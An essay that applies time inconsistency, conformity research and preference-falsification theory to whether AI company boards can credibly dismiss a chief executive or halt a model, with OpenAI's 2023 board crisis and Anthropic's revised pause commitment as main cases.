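Reputation is one answer to a more general problem. A plan can be the best choice when someone makes it but not later, even if their aims have not changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams. But once houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

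Patents have the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. But if inventors expected the government to allow copying, fewer of them would invent.

A board would like everyone to plan for the possibility of a halt. If people assume the board will never order one, the company signs long contracts for computing power, employees accept much of their pay in shares, and customers build their products around the next model. By the time a danger appears, a halt would hurt so many people that the board may honestly judge a release to be better. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on computing from Amazon over ten years, and another $30 billion with Microsoft. A pause could put the company in difficulty with these partners, who are also its investors.

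Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a policymaker considers the whole future at each step. People made their plans earlier, based on what they expected the policymaker to do, and a choice made today cannot change those plans. A company therefore cannot solve the problem just by appointing wiser directors.

The usual remedy is a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same action in all circumstances or different actions in different ones. A company could adopt the second kind, requiring it to stop training whenever a specified test finds dangerous abilities in a model. But if the board can repeal the rule after a positive test, the rule has the same weakness as the original promise.

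Anthropic's safety policy is a partial example. In the 2023 version, the company said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in a new version in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This looks like time inconsistency, since the company gave up a restraint as it became harder to keep. But Anthropic had openly reserved the right in the original policy to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, so it may just have been using that clause.

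*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause, in which the estimated chance fell from about a third to about 2 per cent. The fall is some evidence that people lost confidence in the company's promise to pause if necessary, but it could also mean that they thought a pause was less likely to become necessary.

### The sceptical argument

These ideas can be put together into an argument that removal and halt powers do not restrain anyone. It has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

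1. A removal or halt works only if the board holds to it after the backlash begins.
2. Staff, investors and partners can make holding to it costly.
3. Directors who face such costs tend to give way.
4. The people whom the power is meant to restrain foresee this.
5. The power therefore does not restrain them.

Premise 1 leaves out what a failed attempt can achieve. OpenAI's departing directors obtained an outside investigation and kept Altman off the board for several months. A halt that collapses after three weeks may still have given testers the time they needed. Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A country unwilling to choose all-out war can start a limited war that might get out of hand, and the shared risk may make the enemy stop. A board could do something similar by ordering an outside inquiry into its chief executive. Neither side would control the findings,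 which might leave the board with little choice but to dismiss the chief executive. The inquiry would therefore be a threat even if the directors were reluctant to dismiss anyone on their own judgment.

A revolt also hurts the rebels, which is a difficulty for premise 2. Employees who resign give up pay and perhaps shares, and an investor who withholds money damages a company it partly owns. Their threats have to pass the same test as the board's. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let both sides be unsure how tough the other is. This produces a game of chicken in which each side keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first, and both will almost certainly lose money for a while. A board can win such a contest, but OpenAI's board was badly placed to do so because Microsoft's offer of jobs had removed most of what employees stood to lose by resigning.

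Premise 3 is a claim about how people behave, so experiments on conformity and the records of real boards can test it better than theory can. But we have reasons to take it seriously even before looking at that evidence. Hinks (2025), in *Sacking a CEO can ‘harm a board director’s career’*, reports research suggesting that directors who force out an underperforming chief executive damage their own reputations. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, model a board whose members each have a private impression of the chief executive. All the directors own shares, so they want to replace a bad chief executive. But a director who votes for dismissal and loses faces a chief executive who is still in office and can, for example, block that director's renomination.

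In that model, a board may keep a chief executive who most directors privately think is bad, because each doubts that enough others will vote for dismissal. A larger board has more information but finds it harder to coordinate. Good public news can make the problem worse, because a director with private doubts who sees strong results expects colleagues to support the chief executive and votes the same way. This is a concern for the leading AI developers, whose revenue is growing fast.

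The best objection to premise 3 is that directors differ in what they stand to lose, and a company can choose people who have little to fear. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors vote honestly if their stake in the outcome is large enough compared with what they would suffer from losing the vote. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, argue that shielding a board from shareholders can protect bad chief executives, but can also protect directors from shareholders who are biased or badly informed. They also found evidence that shielding can improve decisions about whom to dismiss. Shielding protects directors much less from pressure by employees, who can resign without a vote. And guardians who own no shares have no financial reason to accept the consequences of dissent, so their commitment to the mission has to be strong enough by itself to make them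 do so.

One objection to premise 4 is that a chief executive can rarely be sure what a board will do, and does not need to be sure to behave cautiously. Suppose that losing the job would hurt nine times as much as getting away with a breach would help. The breach then stops being worthwhile once the chance of a lasting dismissal reaches 10 per cent. A board that was certain to dismiss the executive, but would then give way four times out of five, could still deter the breach because the chance of a lasting dismissal would be 20 per cent. But an executive who expects the board to give way may put the chance well below 10 per cent, particularly after seeing another board fail.

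Even if the first four premises were true, premise 5 would not quite follow. Premises 2 and 3 are about what opponents can do and what directors tend to do, so they support only the weaker conclusion that the power restrains people less than the charter suggests. A legal right can also affect behaviour without anyone fearing a fight. Myerson describes a game in which two people can each claim something valuable or defer to the other. If both claim it, both lose. The game has one stable outcome in which the first person claims and the second defers, and another in which they swap roles. The payoffs don't determine which of these outcomes occurs, so the players need a shared understanding of whose claim comes first.

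A charter can supply that understanding in a company. If everyone expects the chief executive to defer to the board over a release, then deferring is the chief executive's best choice, and employees who expect their colleagues to follow the board's orders have less reason to resist. This kind of authority takes no effort to maintain while nobody challenges it, but one public defeat can change the expectations it depends on.

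### A worked example

How much a loss of nerve matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose that a successful dismissal or halt is worth 10 to the mission and that doing nothing is worth 0. An attempt that the board later reverses costs the mission 6, because the board loses authority and its most committed members. Such an attempt is a backfire: it leaves the goal worse off than inaction would have. If *h* is the chance that the decision holds, acting is worth

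10*h* − 6(1 − *h*) = 16*h* − 6.

This is greater than 0 only if *h* is more than 6/16, or 0.375.

Now suppose that four directors on a board of six voted to act, and the other two want to undo the decision. A tied vote would leave it in force, so it holds as long as at least three of the four stand firm. If each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

*h* = *q*⁴ + 4*q*³(1 − *q*).

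| Chance that each director stands firm (*q*) | Chance that the decision holds (*h*) | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −1.0 |

Four directors should act only if *q*, the chance that each will stand firm, is above about 0.54. They should therefore act if each is 60 per cent likely to stand firm, but not if each is 50 per cent likely. A fairly small loss of resolve can stop a board from acting, and to outsiders that board would look as if it had no objection.

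These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such values for a real board. The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm inaction would do. If doing nothing would cause 4 units of harm to the mission, acting is the better choice once *h* is above 0.125. A board that expects a catastrophe should therefore try to stop it even if it will probably be overruled.

Directors share information and watch one another, so it is unrealistic to assume that they decide independently. If all four always made the same choice, *h* would equal *q*, and acting would be worthwhile even at 0.5. But one director's change of side can also weaken the rest. Suppose each director starts with a 0.8 chance of standing firm, but if exactly one gives way, each of the other three then has only a 0.5 chance of continuing to stand firm. The chance that the decision holds drops from 0.82 to 0.46. Ilya Sutskever's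 change of side in 2023 may have weakened the other directors' resolve in this way, though they have not said so.

The 10 and the 6 measure the mission's gains and losses, not the directors' own. If one director's vote decides the matter, standing firm gains the mission 16, the difference between success and a reversed attempt. A director who believes these figures will give way only if the personal harm from standing firm outweighs that gain. A director whose vote makes no difference suffers the same harm without helping the mission, so each of the four may be tempted to leave standing firm to the others.

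### Yielding, learning and doing nothing

It is hard to estimate any of these probabilities from a board's record. If the chief executive is still in office and the model is still on sale, any of four things may have happened:

- The conditions for using the power never arose.
- They arose, but the directors were afraid to act.
- The directors objected in private, and the chief executive changed course before they had to vote.
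- The directors acted, learned from new evidence that they had been wrong, and reversed the decision.

A board's failure to use its power counts against that power only if the directors were afraid to use it. If they had influence privately, that may even be the best sign that the power works, since Schelling remarks that the most successful strike may be one that never takes place. Milgrom and Roberts's result leads to the same difficulty, because a threat that deters people very well is rarely carried out and so leaves few cases to count. But directors who did nothing can also claim that they exerted influence privately. Documents from the time are better evidence than later recollections. If a launch date moved soon after directors objected to it in writing, they probably had some influence. If they recorded serious concerns and nothing changed, fear becomes a more likely explanation,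 although they may also have been outvoted or persuaded.

A halt can also be misleading. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two most powerful models worldwide to comply with a US government order. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that outsiders would have found it hard to distinguish this from a pause the company had chosen. The suspension provides very little evidence about whether Anthropic's own board would have stopped anything.

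A board that reverses a decision may be yielding to pressure from its opponents, or it may have learned from new evidence that the action was not justified. One sign that it learned is that the directors would still have reversed the decision if the same evidence had reached them quietly, with nobody threatening to resign.

Directors can also learn that their decision will do more damage to the company than they thought. Learning that engineers will leave doesn't reduce the danger that led to a halt, whereas learning that the test results were wrong removes the reason for it. Reversing the decision because of the damage may still be sensible, but it has to count as a failure to stick to the decision. Otherwise opponents could defeat any decision by making it damaging enough, and the board could describe every defeat as the correction of a mistake.

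Observers who cannot tell whether a board is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure will judge all boards more harshly after a reversal. In Kreps and Wilson's game, one retreat proves that the store is weak because a tough store never retreats, but a firm board sometimes should. Suppose that half of all boards are firm and reverse only when they learn they were wrong, which happens 10 per cent of the time, while weak boards reverse 80 per cent of the time. After seeing a reversal, an observer should still give the board about an 11 per cent chance of being firm, down from 50 per cent. A board that was right to reverse would therefore suffer a severe loss of reputation, which gives even honest directors a reason to defend a mistake.

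The board's own explanation is of limited help, because directors who gave in to pressure have every reason to say that new evidence changed their minds. The order of events is harder to fake. If the new evidence came before the threats, or answered a specific charge that the board had already published, outsiders can check whether it removed the reason for acting. They can't check this if the board never stated its reasons.

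## Conformity: why a person gives way to a group

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that directors who would suffer from a backlash tend to give way. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested a simple version of this claim by placing one person in a group whose other members all give the same, obviously wrong answer. People give way in these experiments less often than many textbooks suggest, and small changes to the situation can make them far more or less likely to give way.

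### Asch's line experiments

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, published the first results of his conformity experiments in 1951 and a full account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, in 1956. Groups of about eight male students sat in a classroom and took turns saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were secretly working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, these accomplices all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. Nobody argued with him, and the experimenter showed no surprise at his answers.

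Another 37 students, who judged the lines without hearing anyone else, were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous group were wrong 36.8 per cent of the time, so the group influenced them. But 29 of them (24 per cent) never went along with the group, and only six always did. The median subject went along three times out of 12.

Textbooks tend to leave out how often subjects defied the group. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a survey by Richard Griggs of 20 recent textbooks. Fourteen gave the share of answers that followed the group, and only one gave the larger share that defied it. None mentioned that 95 per cent of the subjects defied the group at least once.

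Asch's subjects were also very consistent. If each answer had been a separate test with a 63 per cent chance of resisting the group, only about one subject in 250 would have resisted all 12 times. Nearly one in four did. Subjects who made no errors in the first half of the session averaged 0.33 errors in the second half, while those who went along with the group all six times in the first half averaged 5.7. A board has to maintain a halt for months. If directors are as consistent as Asch's subjects, those who hold firm at first will probably last longer than they would if every week were a separate test. But Asch's sessions took only 20 minutes, and the pressure stayed the same, whereas at OpenAI it grew. He also could not tell whether his independent subjects had a lasting trait or were just sticking to the course they had started on.

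In interviews afterwards, some independent subjects said they had come to believe the group was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Some of those who yielded had decided that they themselves were wrong. Others did not want to spoil the results, or thought they had a defect they had to hide. All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they did, which is a reason to be wary of directors' own accounts of how they behaved under pressure.

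### Allies, deserters and persistent minorities

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports how often subjects gave wrong answers when groups of different sizes opposed them. Subjects were wrong 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. With four to 15 opponents, the rate stayed between 31 and 37 per cent.

A single ally made a much larger difference. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, subjects went along with the group only a quarter as often. Their error rate still fell to 9 per cent when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the group's choice. A director who objects for a bad reason might therefore make it easier for a colleague with a good reason to speak up.

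Asch also tested what happens when an ally changes sides. Of 27 subjects who began with an ally, 18 made no errors while they had one. After six trials the ally joined the majority, and the subjects then gave way about as often as people who had faced a unanimous group throughout. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. This suggests that Sutskever weakened his colleagues more by switching sides than he would have by resigning. But Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had one another, while Asch's subjects were left alone.

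Allies also help people to defy someone in authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told subjects to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the baseline version, 26 of 40 subjects continued to the highest level. In a variation in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), two actors posing as fellow subjects refused to go on partway through, and only 4 of 40 subjects continued to the end. One refusal may not be enough. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger found that 63 per cent of subjects who saw one person refuse were willing to continue past a critical point, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw no refusal, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

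Dissenters can sometimes move the majority too. In a 1969 experiment, the French social psychologist Serge Moscovici, with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, put two confederates in each group of six and had them call blue slides green. When the confederates did so every time, the other members said green about 8 per cent of the time. When they did so on only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was about 1 per cent. Moscovici concluded that minorities, which lack numbers and power, gain influence by being consistent. The experiment suggests that a small group of directors might persuade some colleagues this way, but even the consistent minority failed to change most answers. OpenAI's directors were not consistent in this sense, since at least some of them were negotiating Altman's return while the board called his dismissal the only path.

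### Disapproval and evidence

Asch's subjects may have gone along with the group to avoid its disapproval (normative influence) or because they treated its view as evidence (informational influence). A director who defers to better-informed colleagues may be reasoning well, even if an outsider cannot tell that the director isn't simply afraid to disagree.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence. They repeated Asch's experiment on 101 students, each in a group with three others. Some students sat face to face with the others. Some sat in booths, answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Some wrote down and signed their own answer before they learned anyone else's, knowing that they would hand it to the experimenter.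 Each student made 24 judgements on which the others were wrong.

| Situation | Average number of errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Face to face, with a signed answer first | 2.5 |
| Anonymous, with a signed answer first | 1.4 |

Anonymity reduced errors but did not eliminate them, which suggests that some students were treating the others' answers as evidence. The reduction might have been larger if all the students in booths had realised that nobody could identify them. In one of Asch's own variations, the subject wrote his answers down while the others answered aloud, and the error rate fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual figure.

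Errors doubled when Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to every member of the five groups with the fewest mistakes, though the prize should have encouraged people to trust their eyes. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the other members, compared with none in the ordinary anonymous condition.

Students who wrote their answer down first made about two-thirds fewer errors face to face and about three-quarters fewer in the booths. Writing gave them a reason to stay consistent with themselves, which competed with their wish to agree with the group. Students who did not sign or hand in their sheet made no more errors than those who signed. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that these students thought others could see what they had written. Writing helped less when students in booths used an erasable pad and knew that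 nobody else would ever see their answer. They made 3.9 errors on average.

### Replications, politics and money

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries that used Asch's task or a close variant. On average, people went along with the group 29 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent in the strictest replications. Conformity was higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s. The averages for single experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, so no single figure describes how readily people conform.

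More recent experiments still find the effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people followed the majority 35.4 per cent of the time. Franzen and Mader also looked for traits that predict who goes along with the group. They found only openness to experience, and they want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval were not reliable predictors. A company would therefore struggle to use a personality test to pick directors who can resist pressure.

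Franzen and Mader also asked subjects for yes-or-no opinions on politics. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects said so too, compared with 29 per cent when the group said the opposite. The average gap over five questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader compare with the error rate for judging lines. But this gap combines the effects of two opposing groups, and no subjects answered alone to provide a baseline. If both groups had equal influence, each moved opinions by about 19 points.

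In Bern, paying people one Swiss franc per correct answer reduced conformity only from 33 to 25 per cent. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that the effect of incentives depends on how hard the task is. Their subjects had to identify people they had briefly seen, after two confederates had given the wrong answer, and the most accurate could win $20. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, the prize cut conformity by about half on easy tasks, to 15 per cent, but increased it on difficult ones. A likely reason is that people who badly want to be right trust their own eyes when they can see clearly and rely on others when they can't.

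Other studies of incentives disagree. In a study of 391 people that Franzen and Mader describe, payment made participants more likely to choose the most popular answer to trivia questions. In another, conformity disappeared when individuals earned their own rewards, but only ten people were in that condition. The interaction that Baron and colleagues found is plausible and would matter a great deal for boards, but the evidence for it comes from small samples.

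### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Directors usually know one another, and Asch thought that friends might be harder to defy. The subjects who most often knew their opponents seemed the most troubled, but they gave way no more often than the rest. Bond and Smith also found little difference between friends and strangers in the American studies, although they cite a Japanese experiment in which friends produced much more conformity. A shared goal may matter more than friendship. Directors are jointly responsible for a company, somewhat as Deutsch and Gerard's students were for their group's score, and that evidence suggests directors would yield more than people who merely sit in the same room.

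Directors also argue, whereas Asch told his confederates not to. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) studied real discussions of a political issue. According to Franzen and Mader, 38 per cent of participants changed their opinion after a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information that contradicted their view. The study had only 58 participants. A good argument may have persuaded some of them, so the 38 per cent figure does not measure conformity alone.

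Judging whether a chief executive is honest or a model is safe is much harder than comparing two lines, and people generally yield more when they are uncertain. Deutsch and Gerard's students made slightly more errors when they had to judge the lines from memory, and Bond and Smith found more conformity in American studies where the right and wrong lines were closer in length. But Deutsch and Gerard suggested, without testing it, that people have little reason to trust others who are just as uncertain. Most of OpenAI's staff had not seen the board's evidence, so their letter was good evidence of whether employees would leave but very little evidence of whether Altman had been honest.

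If Baron and colleagues are right, high stakes should make directors more independent when the facts are clear and less independent when they are not. A board would then find it easier to maintain a halt after a model had failed a test with an agreed pass mark than to stand by a dismissal based on a general pattern of dishonesty. Nobody has tested this on directors, and the study's $20 prize is far smaller than what a board has at stake when a company's future depends on its decision.

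A recorded vote can strengthen or weaken a director's independence, depending on when it takes place. Directors who vote aloud after hearing their colleagues are in the same position as Asch's subjects, while those who have already put a view in writing are closer to the students who signed their answers and then made few errors. The four directors who dismissed Altman had signed the decision before the revolt began, which may help explain why they held out through the weekend. However, Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between answers the majority would learn and answers it wouldn't, so the effect of making an answer public is, on its own, uncertain.

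The hostile majority may also be outside the room, as OpenAI's staff were. This should make it easier for directors to resist, because they can support one another and disapproval probably hurts less from people who are not present. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, argues that normative pressure is strongest face to face and weaker when people only learn what an absent group thinks. Directors may also see the majority as a different group from their own. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 experiment in which public conformity was 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another.

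It therefore matters whether directors see employees as part of their own group. At OpenAI, Sutskever, the director who changed sides, also worked there and had helped to found the company, while the three who held out longer did not work there. This one case cannot establish that he changed sides for that reason, since he also had billions of dollars in shares. The experiments also do not show how a crowd of 750 affects a director. Asch's largest group had about 15 people, and the few later studies that Bond lists used groups of similar size or smaller.

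The most important difference is that the groups in these experiments could make a subject feel foolish, but could not end a career, withhold computing power or leave a company without engineers. A director who reverses a decision because the company would otherwise collapse is not conforming in Asch's sense. The experiments therefore test only part of premise 3. They suggest that disapproval alone often fails to make people yield, particularly if they have an ally and have already committed themselves, but they can't show how directors respond when the people who disapprove can also do serious damage.

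### Loyalty to the chief executive

Social pressure can also stop a board from holding a vote. The economist Randall Morck argued in *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance* (2008) that directors often defer to a chief executive for the same reason that Milgram's subjects obeyed the experimenter. People feel that loyalty to a legitimate authority is right, and they can keep feeling this even as the authority leads them into disaster. Morck noted that Milgram's subjects obeyed less when their peers refused, when two authorities disagreed or when the authority was not in the room. Boards could imitate these conditions with independent directors, a chair who is not the chief executive, and meetings without the chief executive.

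OpenAI's board met some of these conditions. The four directors discussed the dismissal without Altman or Brockman, and each knew that the other three had doubts. Sutskever had waited a year for a board less friendly to Altman, although he described this as a calculation about votes, not a struggle with his own loyalty.

Morck's diagnosis and the proposed cure are both open to doubt. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's subjects continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims, not because they obeyed blindly. If directors behave the same way, one who cares more about the company's mission than about its chief executive may be able to say no without special arrangements. Directors also have selfish reasons to defer, such as wanting the chief executive to support their renomination, so their silence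 is not good evidence of an instinct to obey.

The evidence for independent directors is also weak, as Morck acknowledged. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), found that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better. Profit is a poor measure of whether a board would stop something dangerous, but independent directors are at a disadvantage because they usually know less about the business and depend on the chief executive for information. Morck's remedies deal mainly with pressure from the chief executive before a vote. They would have given OpenAI's directors little protection from the staff's letter, which arrived after they had removed Altman.

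## Preference falsification: when public support hides private doubt

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that staff, investors and partners can make it hard for a board to stand by a dismissal or a halt. OpenAI's staff did this in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened in writing to leave. But they signed in public, and some may have had private doubts about Altman or about leaving. If enough of them did, the revolt was weaker than it looked, and another board might outlast a similar one.

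Preference falsification occurs when perceived social pressure leads people to state a preference in public that differs from the one they hold privately. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in 1987, used it to explain revolutions in papers of 1989 and 1991, and developed it into a general theory in a 1995 book.

### What people gain by speaking or keeping quiet

Cass Sunstein's New Republic review of *Private Truths, Public Lies* sets out three things a person weighs before taking a public position. Intrinsic utility is the value of the outcome itself to that person. Reputational utility is what the person gains or loses through other people's reactions. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks.

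In a large group, intrinsic utility, the benefit a person gets from the outcome itself, has little effect on what people say, because one voice rarely changes the outcome. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, therefore left it out of his model of revolutions. In the model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition, and each side can reward its supporters better as it grows. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and people feel psychological discomfort when they publicly depart from it.

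A simplified version of the model shows how this gives each person a threshold, meaning the share of others who must act before that person will join them. Suppose that staff are deciding whether to sign a letter demanding a dismissed chief executive's return. Let *x* be how much an employee privately wants this, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of colleagues the employee expects to sign. Signing is worth *rS* in reputation and *kx* in honesty. Refusing is worth *r*(1 − *S*) and *k*(1 − *x*). The numbers *r* and *k* measure how much the employee cares about each. The employee signs if

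*S* ≥ ½ + (*k*/*r*)(½ − *x*).

| Private support (*x*) | Threshold if honesty matters twice as much as reputation | Threshold if they matter equally | Threshold if honesty matters half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs alone | Signs alone | 25% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.2 | Never signs | 80% | 65% |
| 0 | Never signs | 100% | 75% |

In the last column, an employee who completely opposes the chief executive's return will still sign once three-quarters of the staff seem likely to, while one who completely supports it will wait until a quarter seem likely to. Social pressure can therefore hide support when a protest begins and doubt once it has grown.

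The preference falsification model fits a staff of hundreds better than a board. A director with one vote in six can easily change the outcome, so how much directors care about the outcome should affect what they say more than it would for staff.

### Why opinion can flip

When people's statements depend on what they expect others to say, the same private opinions can produce very different public ones. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government, and this can continue indefinitely. But if people came to expect more than 20 per cent to oppose it, those with the strongest objections would speak out, which would encourage people with milder objections, until everyone had joined. In another example, the tipping point is 50 per cent, and the opposition settles at 80 per cent. Before expectations shift, an observer would see unanimous public support in both examples.

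Discontent alone does not start a revolt in this model. In a third example, a fifth of the population privately supports the opposition's full programme, but nobody acts because whoever went first would suffer too much.

Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, but 16 months later he had fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran thinks the revolution later seemed inevitable to many people partly because participants exaggerated how early they had turned against the Shah.

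OpenAI's directors also had trouble knowing what employees privately thought. Before the board dismissed Altman, employees had not needed to say publicly whether they would leave if he were fired, which may be why Sutskever misjudged them. By Monday the directors could see hundreds of signatures, but they could not tell how many of the signers would have voted the same way in secret.

### A letter with ten possible signatures

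Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on one person. An employee's threshold is the number of others who must sign before that employee will. If ten employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the employee with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. The employee with threshold 1 then signs, followed by the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

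If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the letter would stop at one signature. One employee would still sign immediately, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter imagined two almost identical crowds of 100 people who might riot. Newspapers would blame "a crowd of radicals" for the riot that everyone joined, but a lone troublemaker when only one person rioted. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

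In the first version of the letter, nine of the ten signers would not have signed on their own, so a board that sees ten names may face fewer than ten determined opponents. If it sees only one name, it can't assume that the other nine people accept its decision, because one more signature might lead the rest to sign.

A high threshold can also reflect personal risk rather than private doubt. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer than tenured teachers before joining a strike, since they have more to lose. The last employee to sign a letter may have agreed with it but delayed out of fear of the board, or may have signed out of fear of colleagues despite disagreeing with it.

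Microsoft's offer of jobs and the names near the top of the letter probably lowered OpenAI employees' thresholds for signing it. In Kuran's model, some people's public positions count for more than others', and Murati, one of those names, had been interim chief executive until the night before. Farnam Street's notes on an interview with Greg Brockman describe the moment when a tweet from Sutskever "changed everything".

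One missing signer probably matters less in a large company than in the ten-person example. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups whose members had an average threshold of 25 per cent. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation, and the cascade failed in the rest. When people instead acted against their thresholds on average about 3 per cent of the time, all the groups reached full participation, because somebody eventually joined early wherever the cascade had stalled. Groups of 1,000 did so even faster, but groups of ten remained hard to predict.

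These are simulations, and nobody has measured the thresholds of a real company's staff. They suggest that with about 770 employees, a letter that most people were fairly willing to sign would have spread even if a few of the early signers had not signed. But on a board of six, one hesitant director could decide the outcome.

### How sincere was the OpenAI letter?

An employee could want Altman back without wanting the directors to resign or planning to leave for Microsoft. The threat to leave is the part staff later disowned most clearly. According to Wccftech, Business Insider interviewed current and former employees who called the move to Microsoft a bluff, and others who had felt pressure to sign the letter. Best of AI's summary of the same report adds that Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match their pay, and some employees doubted it would. Equity packages at OpenAI were worth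 about $2 million over four years.

These accounts are second-hand and do not show how many people felt pressured. Because they are recollections, Kuran's point about Iran also applies. People who have since lost faith in Altman have a reason to remember signing reluctantly, and those who still work for him have a reason to remember signing with enthusiasm.

The best-known person who refused to sign is Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner described pressure to sign. But Aschenbrenner also thought the board should resign, so his refusal did not mean he supported the directors. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, reportedly for leaking. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the company had questioned him about his team's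 loyalty. This may help explain why employees would not want to be among the few who did not sign, although it does not show that OpenAI punished him for not signing.

Former employees also had a financial reason to keep any doubts to themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Simon Willison, found that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they had been content.

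There is also good evidence that much of the support was real. Brockman, Jakub Pachocki and another senior researcher, Szymon Sidor, resigned before there was a letter to sign or a job offer from Microsoft. SemiAnalysis reports that by Saturday night most employees had publicly backed Altman and Brockman. Because their messages were public, employees may still have felt pressure to post them, but nobody had yet organised a count of who was for and against.

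Money is another sincere reason for signing. Fortune (2023) described the employees' planned share sale as "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. An employee who wanted the sale to go ahead would also have voted for his return in a secret ballot, so their signature was not preference falsification. But it is also not evidence that they thought Altman had been honest with the board.

Murati and Sutskever may have sincerely preferred Altman's return to the alternative when they signed the letter calling for it, even though they had serious doubts about him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that both had helped to document complaints about him, which makes them seem the clearest cases of falsification. But their testimony suggests that they signed to save the company.

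The speed at which people signed the letter does not show whether they privately supported it. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600 signers on Monday, and *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported 747 out of 770 by the end of that day. People who agreed with the letter would have signed as soon as they read it, and people who had doubts would have found it much harder to refuse once 600 colleagues had signed, so both groups would have added signatures quickly.

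Most of the staff probably did want Altman back, and considerably fewer wanted to work for Microsoft. That does not mean the directors could safely have ignored the threat to leave. If only one signer in three had meant it, OpenAI would still have lost about 250 people. An engineer who would rather stay may also leave once most of the team has gone. The directors had only days to estimate how many would leave, and no way to ask them privately. Premise 2 therefore holds even if much of a backlash is insincere, although the threat might shrink if the board could survive for a few weeks.

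### Can anyone measure private opinion?

The main objection to Kuran's theory is that private preferences are hard to observe, so the theory can fit any outcome. A supporter can say that staff who revolt had been hiding their discontent, that staff who stay quiet may still be hiding it, and that staff who all sign a letter may be hiding doubts about the letter. Kuran himself remarks that almost any writer with a little imagination can explain a past revolution using almost any social theory.

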